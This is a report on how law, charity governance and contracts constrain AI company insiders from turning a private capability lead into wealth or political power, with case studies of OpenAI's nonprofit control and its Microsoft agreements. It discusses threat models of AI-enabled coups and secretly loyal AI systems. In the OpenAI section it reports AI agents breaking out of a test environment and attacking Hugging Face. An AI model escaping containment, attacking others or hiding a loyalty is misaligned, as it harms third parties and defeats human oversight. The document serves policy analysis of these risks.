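# Legal and contractual constraints on converting private AI capability into power

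## Why law might stop an AI lead from turning into power

AI companies usually have systems that nobody outside them can use. A developer tests a new model and uses it internally for some months before releasing it, often with more restrictions. During that time the company has a capability lead, meaning its AI is markedly stronger than what others can use. Conversion means turning that lead into money, assets, legal authority or political control. Anyone who attempts it has to deal with banks, suppliers, investors, employees and officials, and statutes or contracts govern nearly all of those dealings. Scholars disagree about how well such rules would constrain people with a very strong AI system.

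### What a lead does not supply

Suppose four executives of an American AI developer have an internal model six months ahead of any public one. They want money first, then companies, then political influence. The four are insiders, here meaning executives, directors or employees of a developer who have access to its unreleased systems or plans.

On the first day, the four have a very capable program and little else. The program belongs to the company, whose directors owe duties to other people too, and it runs on computers that the company may well rent on the owner's terms. If the program finds a profitable trade, a broker has to place it and a bank has to hold the proceeds. If it designs a factory, someone has to sell the land and a local authority has to permit the building. If the four try to buy a rival, its shareholders can decline, and competition officials may examine the deal first.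 Staff can resign or tell outsiders what is happening. A government that dislikes what the four are doing can open an investigation, cancel a contract or forbid an export.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise from obstacles like these. They argue that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from any effect on society, and that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy a system rather than when they develop it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists some of the "speed limits" along the way: product development, organisational change and regulation. In medicine, for example, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. Narayanan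 and Kapoor count the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices among the strong limits that regulators already enforce (quoted in AI Futures Project's critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*).

On this view, the law already puts many obstacles in the way of turning an AI lead into power. The argument is persuasive when profiting from the model depends on an institution someone else controls, such as a hospital. It is weaker when four people use the model themselves and don't sell it to anyone. To trade on a financial market, for example, they would need only a brokerage account and could perhaps start within an afternoon.

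### Exclusive access and the loss of refusal

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed statement of the opposite worry, that an AI lead will turn into power, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They ask how one person or a small group could take over a state using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Part of their answer is exclusive access. Rising costs may leave only a few developers at the frontier, and a developer whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead of the rest. Access could also narrow inside the company, because an executive can demand an unrestricted version on grounds of productivity, and human researchers no longer need access once AI systems do the research. They estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

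A developer's leaders might also hide how capable its model is. When Forethought's researchers wrote, no rule required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do. Later that year, California passed SB 53, a transparency law for large AI developers.

Every legal system has also relied on people who can refuse to break the law, and a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that check. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that the law regulates even states and corporations by regulating the humans through whom they act. A company that wants to break the law needs an accountant to book the payment and an engineer to copy the file. Each of them risks prison, and each can refuse or go to the police. The paper calls AI agents that serve their principals without such regard for the law "AI henchmen." AI systems could obey a leader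 openly, or they could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve the customer.

Soldiers and civil servants have also constrained rulers by refusing to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that had to hand power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread in the society it needed to run. He adds that a ruler with good enough AI could replace the people who won't cooperate.

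Davidson does not think a corporate coup would be easy. A company has exclusive access to its own models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily to get it. But the company would have to hide its models' secret loyalty. Someone could discover that loyalty five years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model, and the training records might reveal it sooner. Real military equipment also consists of hundreds of specialised systems that contractors and officers would inspect. There are few precedents. Davidson mentions the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic", but knows of no arms manufacturer that has turned on its own government, because such firms need soldiers whom the army trains and a state buys from several firms.

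A coup is the extreme case, and the four executives would run into the law much earlier, over money and companies. Forethought's researchers take legal rules seriously there but are not very confident in them. They think laws are harder to put in place than company policies, but also harder to remove. They consider contracts between developers and governments especially promising, partly because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. They concede that a determined leader could strip away many safeguards, but argue that many people seize power only when an opportunity happens to arise, so rules that prevent the opportunity may be enough.

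They also see gaps in the law. Some acts that would prepare a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal at all, and others look just like ordinary lobbying. A strong model could also search the law for weak points. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined an AI given all the world's financial information and laws and told to maximize profit legally. Schneier expected it to find new loopholes, some of them beyond human comprehension. Executives whose first aim is money would have reason to use an AI this way.

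### Permission before, punishment after

In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the government enforces its antitrust law too late. A company automates its own research, then most other work, takes in trillions of dollars, and fills factories with general-purpose robots. By the time the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the company is already stronger than the state, and its chief executive responds by ordering the robots to build an army of tiny drones.

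An advance check requires permission, notice or a waiting period before an act takes effect. An after-the-fact penalty is punishment or compensation imposed after an act has been done and discovered. Merger review is typically an advance check, and a fraud prosecution is an after-the-fact penalty.

Penalties deter through expectation. In the economics of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, an offence stops being worthwhile when the likely punishment outweighs the gain. Call the gain G and the penalty F. Let p be the chance that someone discovers the offence, and q the chance that the state can still impose the penalty by then. Deterrence requires

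p × q × F > G.

In a hypothetical case, an offence brings in $100 million, carries a $1 billion penalty and has an even chance of being discovered. If the state is sure to prevail (q = 1), the expected penalty is $500 million, far more than the gain. But if the offender uses the new money, lawyers and political friends to bring q down to one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $50 million and the offence is profitable. So q depends on G, because the more an offence brings in, the harder it becomes to punish.

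Kolt finds a similar weakness in the theory, which goes back to the jurist John Austin, that laws are commands backed by sanctions. Sanctioning an AI agent would mean disabling it, confiscating its assets or destroying it, which may be impossible in practice once the agent is more capable than the people trying to stop it. This reasoning applies only partly to humans who command such agents, because a court can still jail a human. Kolt contrasts Austin with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a working legal system accept rules as standards for their own conduct, whether or not anyone is watching. If the four executives' subordinates accept the law in this way, they are a safeguard that no penalty could replace, at least while the company needs subordinates.

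An advance check applies earlier than a penalty does, while the actor is still too weak to ignore it. It works best when the act cannot succeed without permission. For example, a buyer who needs an official to register a title has to satisfy that official. But a builder can pour concrete without a permit, and the permit rule then works only as a penalty, with all the weaknesses of penalties. An advance check also requires someone to have foreseen the act and written the rule, and whoever grants permission can usually waive the requirement.

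O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, be designed to refuse illegal orders. This requirement would complement liability, which does little in government work because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Inside an AI developer, however, senior insiders may be able to obtain a version of the model without its guardrails. Forethought's researchers therefore want security measures that work even against the most senior executives.

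### How a constraint fails

A rule can stop working without being repealed. One way this happens is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This report later discusses the 2026 US elections as a practical example. AI could add a new form of capture. Kolt warns that if agencies come to use AI agents to decide whom to investigate, the companies that build those agents could steer enforcement towards some laws and away from others. Capture can also produce new rules, and Forethought's researchers expect that a leading developer might lobby for restrictions on its competitors.

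Constraints also fail when the actor changes jurisdiction. Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, observes that large corporations move easily across borders while enforcement is split among small, under-resourced bodies with narrow remits, a point that *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) builds on. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) records industry warnings that the cost of compliance will drive development to less restrictive places. A legislature that believes these warnings may soften its bill before any company leaves. The threat has limits, because data centres and chief executives with families are hard to move.

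Law can also act too slowly. Veitch cites an old technique from finance, "invest first, get approval later", in which a firm makes itself too established to undo. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, regulators of AI concentrate on deployment and operation, by which time developers have made design choices that later legal controls can hardly reverse. The four executives might similarly finish a profitable scheme before any agency had begun to investigate it. One failure can also make another worse, since money that the four make in the second month can pay for lobbyists in the fifth.

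### Law as a source of private power

Veitch, who teaches law in Hong Kong, thinks that treating law only as an obstacle, as the arguments above do, leaves out how much it helps companies. Courts and legislatures created the corporation, and they protect its property and enforce its contracts. Governments buy surveillance and security systems from technology companies, and laws on trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect) shield those systems from public review. Veitch calls the pursuit of large, quick returns at the edge of the law "venture legalism". An example is the scraping of the internet for training data, which the companies call lawful and copyright holders call theft. The scraping has helped the companies grow in the meantime.

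Veitch also takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the point that an act can have full legal authority and still be arbitrary. Until the 1990s, Veitch recalls, English law did not hold a husband accountable for raping his wife, though almost everyone would have said England lived under the rule of law. The natural objection is that England changed that law and a legislature could do the same for AI. Veitch answers that real control over AI would require giving up property, rights and legal personality as modern economies know them. That goes too far, because merger control, licensing and taxation all limit what owners may do without abolishing ownership.

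Veitch also claims that autonomous AI is slipping beyond the categories of legal and illegal altogether. Even if that is true of machines, it matters less for the four executives, who are identifiable people with bank accounts and legal duties. Veitch's more modest claim, that law strengthens private actors, fits their situation closely. The model is their company's private asset because trade secret law and employment contracts stop others from taking it. The same rules stop the four executives from taking it for themselves. Whether these rules do more to protect the company's lead or to restrain its insiders depends on who is trying to do what.

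### The order of the cases

The twelve cases below start inside an AI developer and move outward. The first two, the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI, concern who may direct the company and on what terms it gets computing power. California's SB 53 protects employee whistleblowers, and the Linwei Ding case is about what employees may not take with them. The next two cases, a Google engineer's bets on the prediction market Polymarket and the US register of company owners, concern money. Four cases involve expansion: Nvidia's deal with Groq, xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, and Meta's purchase of Manus. The last two, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and AI money in the 2026 elections, are about politics. In each case, we need to establish which act triggers the law, who has to notice that act, whether the law takes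 effect before or after the harm, who can waive it, and how much time passes between the act, its discovery and the legal consequence.

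## OpenAI's nonprofit control: charity law and company duties

A charity controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and kept control of it. If OpenAI's executives tried to turn a lead in AI capability into private wealth or power, the charity's directors would be the first people with the legal authority to stop them. People have disputed how effective that authority is since 2023.

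### Charity law and the 2023 board crisis

People who give money to a charity give up their claim to it, and the charity's managers must spend it on the stated purpose. The public benefits, but its members usually cannot sue if the managers depart from that purpose. Charitable-trust law leaves enforcement mainly to the state's attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets there.

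The nonprofit's directors also have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully. Directors of an ordinary company serve the corporation and its shareholders, but OpenAI's nonprofit directors serve its mission, so they may make decisions that cost investors money.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need anyone else's permission. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required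 a dismissal.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. Employees who can refuse to cooperate are normally a check on a company's leader, but here they protected him from the directors. If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research, a threatened walkout would put less pressure on the directors, and their formal powers might matter more than they did then.

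### How two states changed the restructuring

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its business into an independent public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

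Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting that balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. The December plan would therefore have ended almost all of the attorneys general's oversight of the company. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change it, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

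The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue when a charity abandons its purpose or transfers its assets for less than they are worth, though neither licenses AI companies. Few investors would put billions into a company while such a suit was pending, so the power to sue worked almost like a power to approve the restructuring in advance. Delaware's Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the terms. Bonta's office in California investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Both then agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group.

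Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, compares the outcome with what came before:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appointment of directors, approval of safety and security decisions |
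| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to further shares |

### The powers on paper

The fullest account of these powers is the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. It can also remove them, and so can two thirds of the shareholders' votes, but the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the foundation held 26% of the shares, the others would have needed about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director it supported. A large funding round in March 2026 may have cut its stake to about 22%, which would lower that figure to about 86%. OpenAI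 reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and selling new shares would lower the figure again.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Delaware law allows this restriction because a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can limit the board's usual freedom to manage. On other matters, the directors may weigh stockholders' financial interests against the mission. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not covering lobbying, for example. A contract giving one favoured customer early access to a new model might also fall outside the rule if the board treated the contract as an ordinary sale.

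A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company also had to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as the company's directors.

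This is an advance check on releases, so it protects less well against insiders using an unreleased model themselves. The four executives imagined earlier could trade, invent or lobby with an internal model and never ask to release it. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so it could perhaps step in. But OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell what the approval right covers.

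The states also receive advance notice. The foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of the foundation's own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the notice period allows three weeks to ask a court for an order.

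The foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and California and OpenAI can end the memorandum by mutual written consent. A future attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could therefore release the company from the memorandum. But Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information, and the state reserved all its rights if OpenAI had not.

### The first year

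The states gave OpenAI one year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. The first was the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, the chief executives of the financial companies Nubank and BNY, but both also joined the company's board. On 9 September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. According to the foundation, Christiano also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

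Christiano's appointment met the deadline with about seven weeks to spare, though the two states had worded the promise differently. Delaware's version called for two foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, and the foundation now has them. California's text refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit, and OpenAI's *Our structure* described a director who would "transition" to the foundation's board alone. Christiano was a newcomer, so if "current" meant someone already serving in October 2025, OpenAI has not done quite what the text describes. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card*, written a year after the deal, accepts that the appointment satisfied the requirement. The practical difference is one seat. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and eight would if OpenAI had moved an existing director instead.

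The safety committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. Neither the models nor the reasons for the delays are public.

Two months later, AI agents running on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) described the warnings that preceded the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind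 the attack, and by then Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement.

It is not known whether anyone told the safety committee about the June and July warnings. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain reported no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. A right to approve decisions is of little use if the committee doesn't hear about them. This would matter even more if insiders were deliberately misusing a model, since they would have reason to keep the committee uninformed.

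Critics argue that nonprofit control is an illusion. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls it unrealistic to expect the nearly identical boards of the foundation and the company to put the mission ahead of profit. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors serving before Christiano's arrival had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and the company's own board decides who counts as independent. The foundation also has a financial reason to hurry because it receives additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had dropped all safety language from its mission statement, but this is weaker evidence because the company also had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 document that lists long-term safety among its principles.

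OpenAI describes its structure as the industry's strongest form of "mission-focused governance". In 2025, Not For Private Gain considered the new structure a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still a loss compared with the old one. The evidence since then supports that view. A foundation committee has held up two models, which it could not have done under the December plan. But there is no public case of the foundation removing a director or overruling the company on a matter the company cared about. For now, the foundation's control depends on nine people who serve both organisations keeping the two roles separate in every meeting.

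### Who can go to court

If those nine people fail in their duty, someone else has to enforce it. The attorney general can always sue to protect a charity, and a director usually can too. For nonprofits incorporated in California, state law also allows suits by officers, people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises. A donor who reserved no rights when making a gift normally has no standing to sue. These limits protect charities from excessive lawsuits but leave enforcement to a few officials with many other duties.

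Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, tried to enforce its mission through a private lawsuit. He sought $150 billion and accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the founding purpose for commercial gain. OpenAI answered that it could not have paid for its research as a traditional nonprofit, and that Musk had once supported commercial structures. In May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland rejected the suit after less than two hours of deliberation. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jurors found Musk had missed the legal time limit, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case.

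The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Had Musk lost on the merits, other charities could have read the case as permission to restructure in the same way. The verdict does show how easily a private plaintiff can sue too late. Musk brought the federal case in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary, and when a company changes in small steps, outsiders have no obvious point at which to sue. Any appeal would have to overcome the finding on timing before a court could consider the other issues. California's attorney general has more time, with ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. The trial was still useful to the public because Kolter testified about the safety committee's two delays.

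After the Hugging Face attack, officials turned to other laws. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. California sued in November, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under unfair-competition and nuisance law and names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company.

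So the official with the strongest charity-law powers over OpenAI sued under laws that apply to any business. A likely reason is that a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, whereas a charity claim would require proof that particular directors had breached their duties. The suit came about four months after the attack, which the victim was the first to notice. Throughout those months, Bonta's office was entitled to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior staff.

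### Insiders who take the opportunity for themselves

The four executives might leave the company's mission unchanged and use its unreleased model to build their own business. Company law has long dealt with this kind of disloyalty under the corporate opportunity doctrine, which bars officers and directors from taking business opportunities that belong to the company.

The leading Delaware case on corporate opportunities is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made candy and drinks and ran its own chain of shops. In 1931 he and a partner acquired the Pepsi-Cola business, which Guth built up with Loft's money, staff and factory. The court made him hand the Pepsi shares over to Loft. Courts applying the test drawn from the case ask whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an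 interest or expectation in it, and whether taking it put the officer in conflict with the company. An officer who first offers the opportunity to the board and is turned down is usually safe from liability.

An AI developer's "line of business" could cover many markets. Loft made sweets and drinks, but a general-purpose model can design medicines, write software and choose investments, and a developer might plausibly enter any of those fields. If the executives ran the model on the company's computers, a court would not need to decide how broad the line of business is, because using company property for private gain breaches the duty of loyalty whatever the new business sells. Ordinary employees owe a narrower duty of loyalty, and their employment contracts usually add to it.

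Since 2000, Delaware law has allowed a corporation to waive part of this protection in advance by renouncing its interest in specified opportunities, or classes of them, in its certificate of incorporation or by a board decision. Venture capital investors often ask for such waivers because they sit on the boards of several companies in one industry. At an AI developer, a broad waiver could let executives keep outside businesses that the company could otherwise claim. Directors who grant a waiver to themselves or their friends can still face a loyalty claim over that decision, and waiving an opportunity does not by itself allow anyone to use the company's models, computers or secrets to pursue it. Delaware companies can also excuse their directors and officers from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

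The doctrine is enforced after a breach, and someone inside the company usually has to notice the breach first. Access logs might record an executive's unexplained use of the model, or a colleague might question it. The company then decides whether to sue, and if its board refuses, a shareholder may try to sue on its behalf. This can take years. Loft got its ruling eight years after Guth took up Pepsi.

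The usual remedy is also a weak deterrent. A court that makes the executives hand over their profits sets the penalty F about equal to the gain G. The condition for deterrence, p × q × F > G, then cannot hold, because neither the chance of discovery (p) nor the chance of successful enforcement (q) can exceed one. An executive who expected to escape the penalty even occasionally would still profit on average. Legal costs, dismissal and disgrace add to F, as does prison if the conduct is also a crime, but fiduciary law alone mostly just takes back the gains of executives who are caught.

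### Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's rival Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but no charity ever owned it. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), commits the company to building and running advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. To protect that purpose, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually elect a majority.

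The trust avoids OpenAI's most obvious weakness because its trustees do not sit on the company's board. But once elected, the directors run the company and must balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests. No publicly known rule bars them from considering money in safety decisions, as one does for OpenAI's directors.

Enforcement of Anthropic's trust is also weaker. In 2023, Anthropic named itself and certain long-standing shareholders as the parties who could enforce the trust agreement. No state official had negotiated its terms. Anthropic also said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors have no such right over the foundation's Class N shares. Only the foundation's directors can give up those shares, and they would have to notify the attorneys general first.

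## Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI: what cloud and investment agreements restrain

Frontier AI developers rarely have enough money or computers, and the companies that supply them ask for promises in return. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and ran the data centres OpenAI relied on. Its agreements with OpenAI are the best documented of their kind, largely because Elon Musk's lawsuit brought internal emails and one complete contract into open court. The agreements let Microsoft block some of OpenAI's plans, but nothing obliged it to use that power for the public's benefit.

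### The clause about artificial general intelligence

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in exchange for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. In its announcement, OpenAI offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). If OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived, Microsoft would get no later models.

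The AGI clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under a charity's control and away from an investor. But the two companies could easily disagree about whether a model met the definition of AGI. In 2023, they reportedly added a financial test. Under that test, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). A model far ahead of every competitor could still fail the test.

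OpenAI alone decided when AGI had arrived, which gave it a way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The companies settled the matter on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed its restructuring, and changed the terms again six months later. The table uses announcements by OpenAI (2025, 2026) and press reports. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

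| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, but an independent expert panel must verify it | Payments no longer depend on the answer |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes models after AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Microsoft has first refusal on new computing | First refusal ends, but API products stay on Azure | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
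| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | 20% through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap |

In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft held a stake of about 27% in the company, then worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay below a computing limit, which was set well above what the leading models of the time needed.

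The first change of 2026 came from OpenAI's deal with Amazon, a competitor of Microsoft. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips. On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it existed, had not changed. Microsoft then "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but never sued, according to the independent research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

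On 27 April the two companies instead announced an amended contract, and both published the same terms. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and in exchange Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. That reading seems right for the payments. But the October terms had also tied Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research to the expert panel's verdict, and the announcement does not mention the panel, so the panel may still matter for those rights.

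This was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). A clause meant to protect humanity from a private monopoly on AGI had lasted about seven years, and contract law let the two companies remove it without asking anyone else. Outsiders can normally enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right, and commercial contracts often expressly rule it out. The public could not read the 2019 agreement until the trial in 2026.

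A stock market listing might make OpenAI's later contracts easier for outsiders to read. In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the US securities regulator, though it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). US rules require a company to publish such a filing before it markets the shares and to attach its most important contracts, but it may black out terms that competitors could exploit.

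### What an investor can block, and what it can see

Investors often negotiate consent rights, which bar a company from making certain decisions without their prior approval. A court can stop a transaction that goes ahead without it. Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions" at OpenAI, including mergers, payments to partners and changes of structure, according to court documents described by GeekWire. These decisions needed approval from investing partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

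That veto mattered in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring closing by the end of the year. Microsoft's bank valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank put it at $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which the new financing diluted to 27%.

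The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were negotiating over the same restructuring, obtained commitments on safety and nonprofit control, while Microsoft obtained shares, a longer licence and cloud orders. This was to be expected, since Microsoft's executives owe their duties to its shareholders. An investor's veto therefore protects the public only when what harms the public would also cost the investor money.

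Consent rights also cover only the decisions listed in the agreement. A merger or a new share structure needs signatures, so the investor finds out about it. But the four executives could use an internal model to trade or plan a takeover without making any decision that needs an investor's consent.

An investor or partner might learn more through information rights. An investor typically receives accounts and budgets and may inspect the company's books, and a partner with a revenue share usually has the right to audit the sales figures. Either can sue if the company refuses. But auditors checking a revenue share look at invoices, which reveal little about what an unreleased model can do. The US National Venture Capital Association's standard investor agreement also lets a company withhold information it reasonably considers a trade secret.

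A board seat gives much wider access to information, because directors can question managers about anything the company does. But what directors learn still depends on what managers choose to report. Two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on social media.

Microsoft has never had a vote on OpenAI's board. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it did not consult Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Over the following weekend, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman then asked Nadella and his colleagues about possible new directors, and they rejected at least one candidate. Microsoft's money and job offers gave it influence over the board that its contracts did not. It later took a non-voting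 observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### Why Microsoft might not enforce its rights

A licence and an exclusivity clause are private rights, so only the company that holds them can sue over a breach. Breaches of exclusivity are fairly easy to detect because a competitor has to advertise what it sells, so Microsoft did not need an auditor to discover OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Microsoft could have asked a court to block any part that broke the contract, but it renegotiated within about two months.

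Microsoft had much to lose from a lawsuit. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, had predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn more from cloud sales than from the investment itself. Prior (2026) reported in *Foreign Policy Journal* that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Corden (2026), writing for *Windows Central*, put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. By October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reported $10 billion from OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

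Despite these figures, Microsoft might still act on serious misconduct at OpenAI. It has reason to watch its partner closely, since a scandal would reduce the value of its stake. But its incentive is to raise a problem privately and settle it with a better contract. Both companies also have more to lose from a public dispute as OpenAI approaches a stock market listing.

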